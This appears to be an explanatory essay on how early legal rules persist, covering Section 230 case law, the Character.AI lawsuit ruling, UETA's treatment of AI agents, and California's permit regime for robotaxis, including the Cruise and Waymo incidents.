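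In 2007 the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer argued that the law can improve even when judges are biased. Judges in their model cannot overrule a precedent, but with some effort they can distinguish it, which means deciding the new case differently because of a fact the earlier court did not consider. Suppose one court makes liability for a crash depend on the car's speed alone. A later judge who dislikes the result can add that it also matters whether the driver had a licence. The judge may only be acting out of sympathy for pedestrians, but the rule now takes account of a relevant fact it used to ignore. As judges with different biases add facts in this way, their biases tend to cancel out and the added information stays in the rule. The law therefore improves on average, though it becomes fully efficient only under special conditions.

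The cases about parked cars show that the argument depends on judges who disagree with one another and a steady supply of lawsuits. In those cases, three courts in a row agreed, and an early ruling that seems to settle the question discourages people from suing. Where both conditions were present, as with crash design in the late 1960s, courts corrected the early rule quickly by legal standards. Even so, the court that had decided *Evans* took eleven years to abandon it, although *Larsen* was available for most of that time.

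## Early internet law: rules for message boards applied to the whole web

Congress passed a law for the internet in 1996 after only two notable trial-court rulings, both about message boards, whereas the law of car accidents grew out of decades of lawsuits. One sentence of that law now protects search engines, online marketplaces and social media feeds.

### Two message boards

In the early 1990s CompuServe sold dial-up access to more than 150 discussion forums. A contractor managed its journalism forum, which carried Rumorville, a daily gossip newsletter about broadcasting. The makers of a rival newsletter sued CompuServe, claiming that Rumorville had published lies about them. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge in New York compared the company to a bookshop or a library, which cannot read everything it carries. CompuServe would be liable only if it knew or had reason to know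 about the statements. It did not, because it didn't review issues before Rumorville's publisher uploaded them.

Prodigy, a competitor, advertised itself as a service for families. It published rules for posts, used software to screen out offensive words and had people enforce the rules on its boards. In 1994 an unidentified user wrote on one of them that Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, had committed fraud in a share offering. The firm sued. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York state judge held that Prodigy had made itself a publisher, like a newspaper, by choosing to control what appeared. (Stratton Oakmont's founder later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

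Together, the rulings gave online services a reason not to moderate. A service that removed nothing could claim the same legal protection as a bookshop, but one that deleted obscenities could be held liable for any libel it missed.

Courts might have fixed this without Congress, which passed Section 230 in 1996. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court applied ordinary libel law and held that Prodigy was not the publisher of abusive messages an impostor had sent through its service.

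### The words of Section 230

Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden drafted Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act largely in response to the Prodigy ruling. Its central sentence, which Schneier quotes in *AI and Liability* (2026), bars anyone from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider".

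Most later disputes have been about a few of these words. The statute defines an interactive computer service as roughly any service that lets multiple users reach a server, so it was never limited to message boards. The word "another" limits the protection to material someone else supplied. A company that is responsible even in part for creating or developing the material is also a content provider, and loses the defence for that material. The sentence mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors, the category the judge had put CompuServe in.

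Congress could have undone the Prodigy ruling more narrowly, by declaring that moderation does not turn a distributor into a publisher. Judges had to decide whether the law it passed did only that or much more.

### Zeran and the broad reading

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone used an AOL message board to advertise T-shirts with jokes about the attack. The notice told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with it. Zeran complained and AOL took the notice down, but new ones appeared. Within days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. According to Chief Judge Wilkinson's summary in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran argued that Section 230 left services liable once they had notice of a defamatory post. On this view, even if AOL was not a publisher, it was liable as a distributor because it knew about the posts.

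Wilkinson's court rejected the distinction. It reasoned that libel law treats distributors as a kind of publisher, so a ban on treating AOL as a publisher protected it in both roles. It also worried about what services would do if a complaint could make them liable. An invented calculation shows why. Suppose a post earns its host one cent, and losing a lawsuit over it would cost $50,000. If *p* is the chance that the complaint is sound, keeping the post makes financial sense only when

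*p* × $50,000 < $0.01,

which means *p* must be below one in five million. A host that cared only about money would remove almost anything on request, true or false. The trouble is that the court's answer has the opposite fault. With no liability even after notice, the same host has no legal reason to remove a post it knows to be a lie.

An early critique, FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, called the ruling wrong on every ground and found it ironic that Wilkinson had discovered a broad commitment to free speech in a law meant to encourage screening. That objection is only partly fair, since Section 230 opens with findings that praise the internet as a forum for political debate. But the court could also have read the law more narrowly. Even FIRE, a free-speech group that likes the result, concedes in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the outcome "was not a foregone conclusion".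 By FIRE's account, Zeran was the first case to describe the provision as an "immunity", and hundreds of courts then adopted its reasoning.

### From chat rooms to feeds

The Supreme Court declined to hear Zeran's appeal in June 1998, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Zeran v. America Online, Inc*. Two months earlier, a trial judge in Washington had already applied the ruling beyond message boards, in a libel suit that a White House aide brought against AOL and the gossip writer Matt Drudge. AOL was paying Drudge $3,000 a month for a column. The judge wrote that the aide would have had the better argument on a clean slate, but held that Section 230 protected AOL.

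Courts also applied the rule to claims other than libel. In *Doe v. AOL* (2001), a mother claimed that AOL had negligently allowed a man to use its chat rooms to sell sexual images of her son. Florida's Supreme Court followed *Zeran* and ruled against her by four votes to three.

Later courts applied the same reading to services that barely existed in 1996:

| Service | Case | What the plaintiff complained of | Result |
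|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | *Gentry v. eBay* (2002) | Sellers' forged autographs | Protected |
| Flatmate finder | *Roommates.com* (2008) | Compulsory questions about sex and children | Not protected |
| Search engine | *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) | A Google result that ran a man's name together with text about a child-abuse case | Protected |
| Social feed | *Force v. Facebook* (2019) | Algorithms that recommended Hamas's posts | Protected |
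| Marketplace | *Erie v. Amazon* (2019) | A headlamp that started a house fire | Not protected |

Courts extended the message-board rules to the rest of the web in short steps. Drudge's column resembled a post, and an eBay listing resembled a classified advertisement. Google's software had chosen and trimmed the words in the search result, but other people had written them. By the time judges considered feeds personalized for each user, courts had been treating the arrangement of other people's material as publishing for two decades.

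The cases that came out the other way show that the statute's wording still mattered. Roommates.com had written the questions itself. The Amazon ruling came from the same appeals court as Zeran, which reasoned that a buyer suing over a faulty lamp is treating Amazon as a seller and not as a publisher. (Amazon won on other grounds.)

### What kept the rule in place

The rule lasted largely because of the statute's text. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state law, so a state court that preferred a duty to act on complaints couldn't develop one case by case, as courts did with the design of cars. Precedent made the reading hard to overturn in the lower federal courts, and the Supreme Court passed up a chance to review it in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), deciding the case on other grounds.

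Companies also built businesses that would be hard to run under a different rule. A firm that publishes millions of posts a day without reading them first needs to know that one libel will not ruin it. Those companies had the money to defend the rule in court and in Congress. The United States wrote a version of the rule into its trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, which took effect in 2020, so weakening the rule at home could now raise a question under that agreement.

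This history is consistent with lock-in, but the rule could equally have lasted because it works. Many internet users, not only the companies, think it does. Congress can also amend the statute, as it did in 2018 when it added an exception for sex trafficking over objections from much of the industry.

### Copyright started from another model

The best comparison to Section 230 is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed two years later, in 1998. It dealt with the same services and a similar problem, but copyright owners were well organised and Section 230 had left intellectual property out. The result was a notice-and-takedown system. A host owes no damages for a user's infringing upload if it did not know about the infringement, removes the upload promptly after a proper notice, and meets some other conditions, such as having a policy for banning repeat infringers. If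 the user sends a counter-notice, the host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues.

The table shows what each rule means for the host of an unlawful post.

| Rule | Nobody has complained | Host knows and leaves the post up |
|---|---|---|
| *Cubby* (distributor) | Usually not liable | Liable |
| *Stratton Oakmont* (publisher) | Liable | Liable |
| Section 230 after Zeran | Not liable | Not liable |
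| Copyright notice-and-takedown | No damages | May be liable |

Both regimes are still in force and apply to the same companies. YouTube can ignore a letter about a libellous video but has to act on one about a pirated song. The technology doesn't easily explain that difference. The European Union provides further evidence that another rule was workable. Its 2000 directive on electronic commerce made hosts responsible for most kinds of illegal material once they knew about it, and a 2022 law kept that approach. Facebook and YouTube operate there too, although they first grew under American law.

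But Wilkinson's fear of excessive removal was reasonable. Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a large sample of automated copyright notices in 2016 and found that nearly a third were of questionable validity. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, then, a better rule than Section 230 may have been feasible, but nobody has shown that its benefits would have exceeded its costs.

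The copyright model has also spread since then. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

### Suing over the design

Lawyers who could not get past Section 230 eventually began suing over product design instead of posts. In 2017, three young men in Wisconsin died when their car left the road at over 110 miles an hour. One of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed on a photo. Their parents sued Snap for designing a feature that encouraged reckless driving. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let the case proceed because the claim, which did not depend on anyone seeing the photo, treated Snap as the maker of a product.

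In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), an appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a video to a ten-year-old girl, who died after attempting the dangerous "challenge" it showed. Weeks earlier, the Supreme Court had reasoned in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform's choices about what to display can be its own protected expression. The appeals court applied that reasoning to TikTok's recommendations and concluded that they were not information from "another" provider, as Section 230 requires. A platform that argues its feed is speech to defeat a regulation may therefore lose its immunity for the feed.

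Other courts disagree. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the appeals court that decided *Zeran* relied on that case again when it dismissed a claim that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston.

The design theory has now reached juries. In Los Angeles, a young woman blamed her poor mental health on an addiction to social media that began in childhood. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, as Education Week's *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026) reports. On 25 March 2026, the jury found against Meta and YouTube, a day after a New Mexico jury found against Meta in a suit over children's safety, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million.

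Meta invoked Section 230 to challenge the verdict. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* describes its argument that the woman was addicted to what other people had posted, not to the platforms. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that in June the judge refused to overturn the verdict. An appeals court could still side with Meta. The damages are trivial for companies of this size, but thousands of similar claims are pending.

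Congress has done less than the courts to limit Section 230. In December 2025, Senators Lindsey Graham, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would repeal the section two years after the bill became law. Section 230 was still in force when Meta relied on it six months later. Since 1996, judges have narrowed the rule mostly by deciding that particular cases fall outside it.

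### Garcia v. Character Technologies

People suing over chatbots could take the same route. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, after months of conversations with chatbots on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders and later licensed the technology. Her testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), includes the full text of Judge Anne Conway's May 2025 ruling in Florida.

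It was a ruling on motions to dismiss. The judge had to assume that everything in Garcia's complaint was true, and decided only which claims could continue. She made no finding that the chatbot caused the death or that anyone was liable. Section 230 does not come up in the ruling at all. The main defences were these:

| Defence | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| The First Amendment protects the chatbot's output | The company may assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output is speech |
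| The app is not a product | It is one for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it |
| The defendants owed no duty of care | Garcia had sufficiently alleged one, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Google neither made nor distributed the app | Claims against Google as the maker of a component, and for aiding and abetting, could continue |
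| A Florida court has no power over the founders | Rejected for the time being; they could raise it again after 90 days |
| The claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress fails | Accepted; she dismissed that claim for good |

Claims for negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment also survived.

The obvious reason the defendants didn't raise a Section 230 defence is that the law covers only information provided by "another", and a chatbot composes its own sentences. Schneier makes a similar point about Google's AI summaries, which rewrite other people's words, whereas a search engine only pointed to them. A German court has treated those summaries as Google's own statements. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that the defendants based their speech argument on users' right to listen so that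 they wouldn't have to say whether they were the publisher, and could still deny it in a libel case.

The ruling shows how judges borrow from earlier technologies. The defendants compared their chatbots to video-game characters and to people on social media, both of which have had First Amendment protection. Conway replied that the defendants had not explained how the chatbots were similar to these, which was what mattered. But she also relied on analogies. She followed a Florida trial court's decision about a Lyft driver who hit someone, allegedly because the Lyft app was distracting, to separate an app's defects from its ideas. She drew her doubts about whether the chatbots' output was speech partly from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody*, which was about software that removes posts.

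Goldman thinks there is no real line between defects and ideas, because nobody can describe what is wrong with an app without describing what it does. That seems right for a chatbot's affectionate manner, which is a design choice but consists entirely of words. The argument is less convincing for age checks. Goldman argued that a missing age check can't be a defect because the First Amendment forbids the government to require one, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.

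Character Technologies wanted an immediate appeal, and FIRE supported it, citing Zeran as a warning. FIRE argued that one early ruling can put the law on a "seemingly permanent path", so a higher court should review it quickly. No appeals court decided the question before the case ended. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). CNN's Duffy reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

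The best-known American ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech came from a single trial judge. It is provisional, and other courts need not follow it. The settlement removed the most direct chance to confirm or correct it. The ruling may still shape later law as Zeran did, but Zeran was decided by an appeals court interpreting a statute.

### A 1999 law for ordering software

Most of the United States already has a statute for contracts made by AI agents, the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA). The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, made up of lawyers appointed by the states, drafted this model law (1999) for legislatures to copy. The law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* applies UETA to AI agents and reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

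Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records "without review or action by an individual". The drafters had simple systems in mind. In one of their examples, a website takes an order for a book. In another, a carmaker's computer orders parts when stock figures fall within a preset range, and the supplier's computer confirms the order.

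Section 14 makes such contracts valid. Two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form one. The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. They regarded the machine as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results.

Under Section 10, a shopper who makes a mistake, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100, can get out of the order if the seller's website offers no chance to correct it. The shopper must promptly report the error, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and not have benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract but can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation screen, which the drafters hoped sellers would do.

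Suppose the shopper tells an AI agent to buy 100 and the agent orders 1,000. Section 14 still lets the agent form a contract. Section 10's exception covers an error "made by the individual", and the drafters' comment leaves errors by an electronic agent to the parties' contract and the general law of mistake. Even if a court extended Section 10 to the agent's error, the seller could point to its confirmation screen, which the agent clicked through and no human saw. Section 10, which protects people who deal with machines, therefore gives little help to a shopper who buys through an AI agent.

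This rule has spread from one setting to another without anyone amending it. Yet UETA is a weaker case of lock-in than Section 230, because its drafters deliberately decided so little. They left contract terms and the law of mistake to each state's existing rules. They also foresaw that software might "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and invited courts to interpret the definition accordingly. People still reach the basic principle independently. Schneier, without relying on UETA, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. The error rule looks more like a relic, and dozens of legislatures would have to act to replace it.

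UETA also has nothing to offer outsiders. It applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically.

### Can rule-makers know what will matter?

If some features of a technology stay the same as it develops, early rule-makers could avoid much of this trouble by identifying those features and basing their rules on them. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, drawing on the history of internet law, proposed something like this for robots in 2015. He argued that lawyers should identify a technology's "essential qualities" and then ask what problems they pose. For robots, these were embodiment (software that can cause physical harm), emergence (useful behaviour that nobody can fully predict) and social valence (people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were alive).

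Jack Balkin (2015), in *The Path of Robotics Law*, replied to Calo that a technology's important features depend on how people use it. Thirty years earlier, the essential feature of a mobile phone would have seemed to be that it could make calls away from home. In 1991 people used the internet mostly for email and exchanging files, and its important features seemed to be anonymity and the ability to cross borders. By the late 1990s people worried about filtering and surveillance, and a few years later they were excited about organising strangers cheaply. Calo thought the internet's main legal problems had become clearer and more stable over time, but Balkin suspected they only looked that way in hindsight.

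Early rules can affect what later lawyers notice, as well as what they decide. Balkin's best example is that robots' ability to physically injure people seems new to lawyers partly because judges had limited liability for the purely economic losses that software causes, and because Congress had passed immunities such as Section 230. If early internet law had been stricter, a robot that broke someone's arm would have seemed less new.

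The two scholars disagree less than this suggests. Balkin accepts that emergence is a useful idea, and objects mainly to treating it as a timeless property. The statutes of the 1990s give each of them some support. UETA's drafters focused on the absence of human review, which is still the feature that matters when an AI agent places an order. Section 230's test is whether someone else wrote the content. That was sensible for message boards, which did little more than store posts and show them in order. The test still works for a libellous comment, but it does not settle who is responsible for the order in which a service shows videos to a child.

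## Robotaxi permits: who answers and what is measured

Permits let lawmakers avoid some of this guesswork. Lawmakers can forbid an activity unless an agency approves it, and let the agency revise its conditions as it learns which features of the technology matter. California has regulated driverless cars this way since 2014. The main business it has dealt with is robotaxis, self-driving taxis that a company runs as a fleet.

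### How a permit works

A company applies for a permit by describing its car and the conditions in which the car can drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and weather. If the agency approves, the company takes on obligations. In California, for example, it must carry $5 million of insurance and give police and fire crews a plan for dealing with its cars. It then has to report data on how the cars perform. If the company breaks the permit's terms, or the cars prove dangerous, the agency can suspend the permit.

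Suspending a permit puts the burden on the company rather than the accident victim. In court, an injured person has to find a lawyer and prove a case, often over several years, whereas a suspended company earns nothing until it satisfies the agency. But a suspension doesn't compensate the victim, and the agency depends on the company for much of its information.

### Two regulators in California

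The legislature allowed testing on public roads in 2012, with a driver in the car, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued testing rules in 2014. In April 2018 the DMV began allowing cars with nobody at the wheel. A company could test them under a testing permit but needed a deployment permit before it could charge passengers. The rules excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds, which kept out most trucks.

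A robotaxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission already regulated limousines and then Uber and Lyft, and it put robotaxis in the same legal category. The DMV therefore decides whether the car may drive, and the commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. California's cities license ordinary taxis, but San Francisco had no robotaxi permit to grant or refuse because robotaxis fell under an old category for chauffeured cars, which had little to do with self-driving.

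In January 2023, San Francisco's transportation authority, which could only object, asked the commission to reject citywide commercial service by Waymo, Google's sister company. It cited emergency calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic for minutes to hours. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes what happened after the commission approved round-the-clock service by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in August 2023. Within days, Cruise cars froze at intersections and obstructed emergency crews, and one collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke the permit. It judged both too drastic and persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

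### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had shown officials a video of the crash that ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to the federal regulator also omitted the dragging. In November 2024 the company admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000. By the end of that year General Motors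 had stopped funding the robotaxi business.

The collision is weak evidence about driverless cars in general, because it was a rare sequence of events that a human driver started. It is better evidence about the permit system, which works only if companies tell the regulator what their cameras recorded.

The traffic jams of August shaped the rules that followed at least as much as the collision did. In 2024 the legislature passed Assembly Bill 1777 in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. It requires companies to staff an emergency telephone line and give crews at the scene a way to talk to them. Officials can also declare an area off limits, and under the DMV's rules the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

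The DMV finished a wider revision of its rules in April 2026. It can now restrict a company's fleet size, hours, roads or weather conditions, or require a person in the car. The Assembly's paper notes that these powers mirror the voluntary cut that the DMV had arranged with Cruise, so an improvised measure became a permanent rule. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) also describes stricter permit requirements. A company must test a light vehicle for 50,000 miles at each stage, first with a safety driver and then without one, and submit a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. Trucks, which the DMV now allows, require 500,000 miles. The commission's separate requirements did not change, as the law firm Covington (2026) notes.

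### The freeway order of November 2026

The two regulators soon diverged again. In August 2026 the commission let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes what led to the order. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo had already paused freeway trips in May after its cars entered construction zones, and had begun to resume them by late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026). The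 DMV concluded that the earlier fixes had not worked. Before it lifts the restriction, it wants proof that the cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles.

Under the 2018 rules, the DMV would have had to either suspend the whole service or ask Waymo to act voluntarily. The narrower order stopped freeway trips but let trips on ordinary streets continue. Waymo also stopped freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, so the order had effects there without officials in those states having to copy it. Waymo probably judged that it would be hard to defend continuing these trips elsewhere once one regulator had identified a hazard. If so, a rule could spread faster this way than through precedent or statute.

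### Disengagements and what replaced them

For more than a decade, California's best-known measure of self-driving technology was the disengagement report. A disengagement occurs when the self-driving system fails and switches off, or when the test driver takes over for safety. Companies had to report their counts each year, and journalists used them to rank the companies.

A hypothetical comparison shows why that was a mistake. Two companies each test for 100,000 miles. One drives in quiet suburbs and tells its test drivers to intervene only when a crash looks imminent. It reports five disengagements, or one every 20,000 miles. The other drives downtown at rush hour and tells its test drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt. It reports 100 disengagements, or one every 1,000 miles. The first company looks twenty times better but may well have the more dangerous car. The measure also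 gives companies a reason to discourage their test drivers from being cautious.

Disengagement reports made some sense in the first deployment setting, where an engineer sat behind the wheel and wanted to know where the software struggled. They became less useful once the cars had no driver. Companies did not have to file them for deployed cars, and by September 2025 Waymo was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California. The DMV abolished the reports in April 2026, several years after they had stopped being useful, but nobody had to overturn a precedent or pass a statute to remove them.

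Companies must now report system failures, miles travelled and immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Disengagement reports had never covered such events. Dispatchers called the company 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Since July 2026 companies have had to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds.

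The DMV also requires companies to report hard braking by cars on testing permits, because other drivers often run into the back of self-driving cars. A company must report braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second if the car slows by 3 metres per second (about 7 mph) or more on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher. At exactly 5 metres per second squared, slowing by that much takes 0.6 seconds, so the rule covers quite brief braking. Deployed cars, which carry the public, are exempt, much as they were from disengagement reports.

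### Crash reports

Crashes are a better guide to safety, but raw counts are misleading. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, including minor ones. Waymo says that in 41% of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that damage only property go unreported to the police. A simple count therefore compares nearly all of robotaxis' minor crashes with a minority of other vehicles'.

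Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, assembled 2,450 separate incidents from the federal files and found further problems with the data. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, but Cruise entered a remote operator, so selecting the "None" cases from 2021 to 2024 yields 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing is a poor sign of severity because companies tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even after light damage. Only the company's car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other party's was.

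The companies also write the crash descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. Using a language model to classify these crashes from the companies' descriptions gave the same result in only seven. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone lied, but the wording tends to favour the company, and anyone who relies on it will get a biased account.

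California now requires every permit holder to report crashes in the federal format, and will keep requiring that format even if NHTSA drops its own order. This protects the state's crash reporting from a change in federal policy, but it also writes the format's flaws into state rules that could outlast the federal order.

### A traffic ticket with no driver

Traffic law, like the early automobile cases, assumes that a car has a driver. In September 2025 police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because it had no driver. AB 1777 lets an officer issue a "notice of noncompliance" to the company instead. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer believes the car's driving endangered people.

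The DMV describes this as a power to cite companies for moving violations, but the Assembly's paper is more sceptical. A notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may depend on the company to report its own violation. It is now clear who answers for the violation, but a notice is a weaker punishment than an ordinary ticket. The notices may still be useful as data, since a cluster of them could justify restricting the permit.

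### How safe Waymo's cars have been

Despite their faults, the crash reports support the conclusion that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. Waymo's own figures run to June 2026. An independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, uses reports from July 2021 to December 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of insurance claims, which don't depend on a company's description of a crash.

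| Source | Driverless miles | What it counts | Waymo compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 0.67 against 3.77 per million miles (82% fewer) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes in which an airbag deployed | 0.29 against 1.61 per million miles (82% fewer) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 0.01 against 0.21 per million miles (95% fewer) |
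| IIHS | About 50 million | Crashes serious enough to report to police | 68% fewer |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for injury | 92% fewer |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for property damage | 88% fewer |

The IIHS result varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. The study is based on 64 driverless crashes in total.

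Deaths are too rare to compare in this way. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles would produce only about three. Waymo's human benchmarks also leave out freeways, where the DMV found an imminent hazard. Driving into a closed construction zone without hitting anything doesn't appear in the table. A car with an excellent record on city streets may still not be ready for a different kind of road, and permits that name road types allow for that.

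### Texas, Arizona, Britain and Congress

Texas began with almost no permit system. In 2017 its legislature allowed driverless cars, barred cities from regulating them, and made the owner of the automated driving system the operator under traffic law. Since May 2026, a 2025 law has required companies to get state authorisation before running commercial driverless services. Companies certify that they meet the conditions, and the state can suspend or restrict their authorisation. Arizona still relies mainly on a company's written statement that its cars comply with the law, plus a plan for the police.

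Texas's lighter rules attracted business. Aurora, a trucking company, began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in 2025, while California still excluded heavy trucks. California had set its weight limit when the industry was mostly passenger cars, and kept it until 2026.

Britain started late and also chose permits. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle only if a named company takes responsibility for how it drives. A separate licensed operator is responsible for services that have nobody in charge on board. The government planned to offer permits for pilot taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to bring most of the Act into force in the second half of 2027. Texas and Britain could both see California's experience and still moved towards requiring approval in advance, which suggests that permits are more than a historical accident.

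Britain requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a higher standard than the one used in American comparisons. Waymo's benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The company says a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable but difficult, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

Congress could override much of the state system. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating the design and performance of self-driving cars, but the Senate never passed it. In early 2026 the House was considering another bill with the same name, the SELF DRIVE Act, which would require companies to prepare a safety case and would again limit state rules. California was still using its powers in November 2026.

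### When the car belongs to its driver

Responsibility is easy to assign in a robotaxi fleet because one company typically develops the software, chooses the routes, maintains the cars and holds the permit. Unlike *Lewis v. Amorous*, a robotaxi crash involves no careless borrower, and the passenger has no duty to watch the road. Victims know whom to sue, though they may still have to prove negligence or a defect.

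Owning a self-driving car does not by itself make a company answerable for a crash if a person sits at the controls. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The legal focus stayed on the human, as it had with autopilots on early aircraft.

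Tesla's Autopilot raises the same problem on a larger scale. It steers and brakes, but the owner has to supervise. After Joshua Brown died in a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida in 2016, the state highway patrol blamed a truck driver who had crossed his path. NHTSA then found that Brown should have seen the truck. The National Transportation Safety Board examined the software more closely. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the software's data showed Brown's hands had been off the wheel for 37 of the 37.5 minutes on Autopilot.

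In August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found the driver, George McGee, 67% responsible for a fatal crash and Tesla 33%. McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

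The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's third came to $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that McGee had already settled. If the same car had been a robotaxi, no driver would have shared the blame, and the company might have owed the full $129 million even without punitive damages.

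Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Electrek (2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that she found no new arguments in Tesla's motion.

Tesla took the case to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, where it was still pending in the summer of 2026. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the court to reject any duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features", an argument similar to those made in the early fights over crash design. The attorneys general of the same three states also backed Tesla, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026). They want the court to throw out the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's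 share of the compensatory damages.

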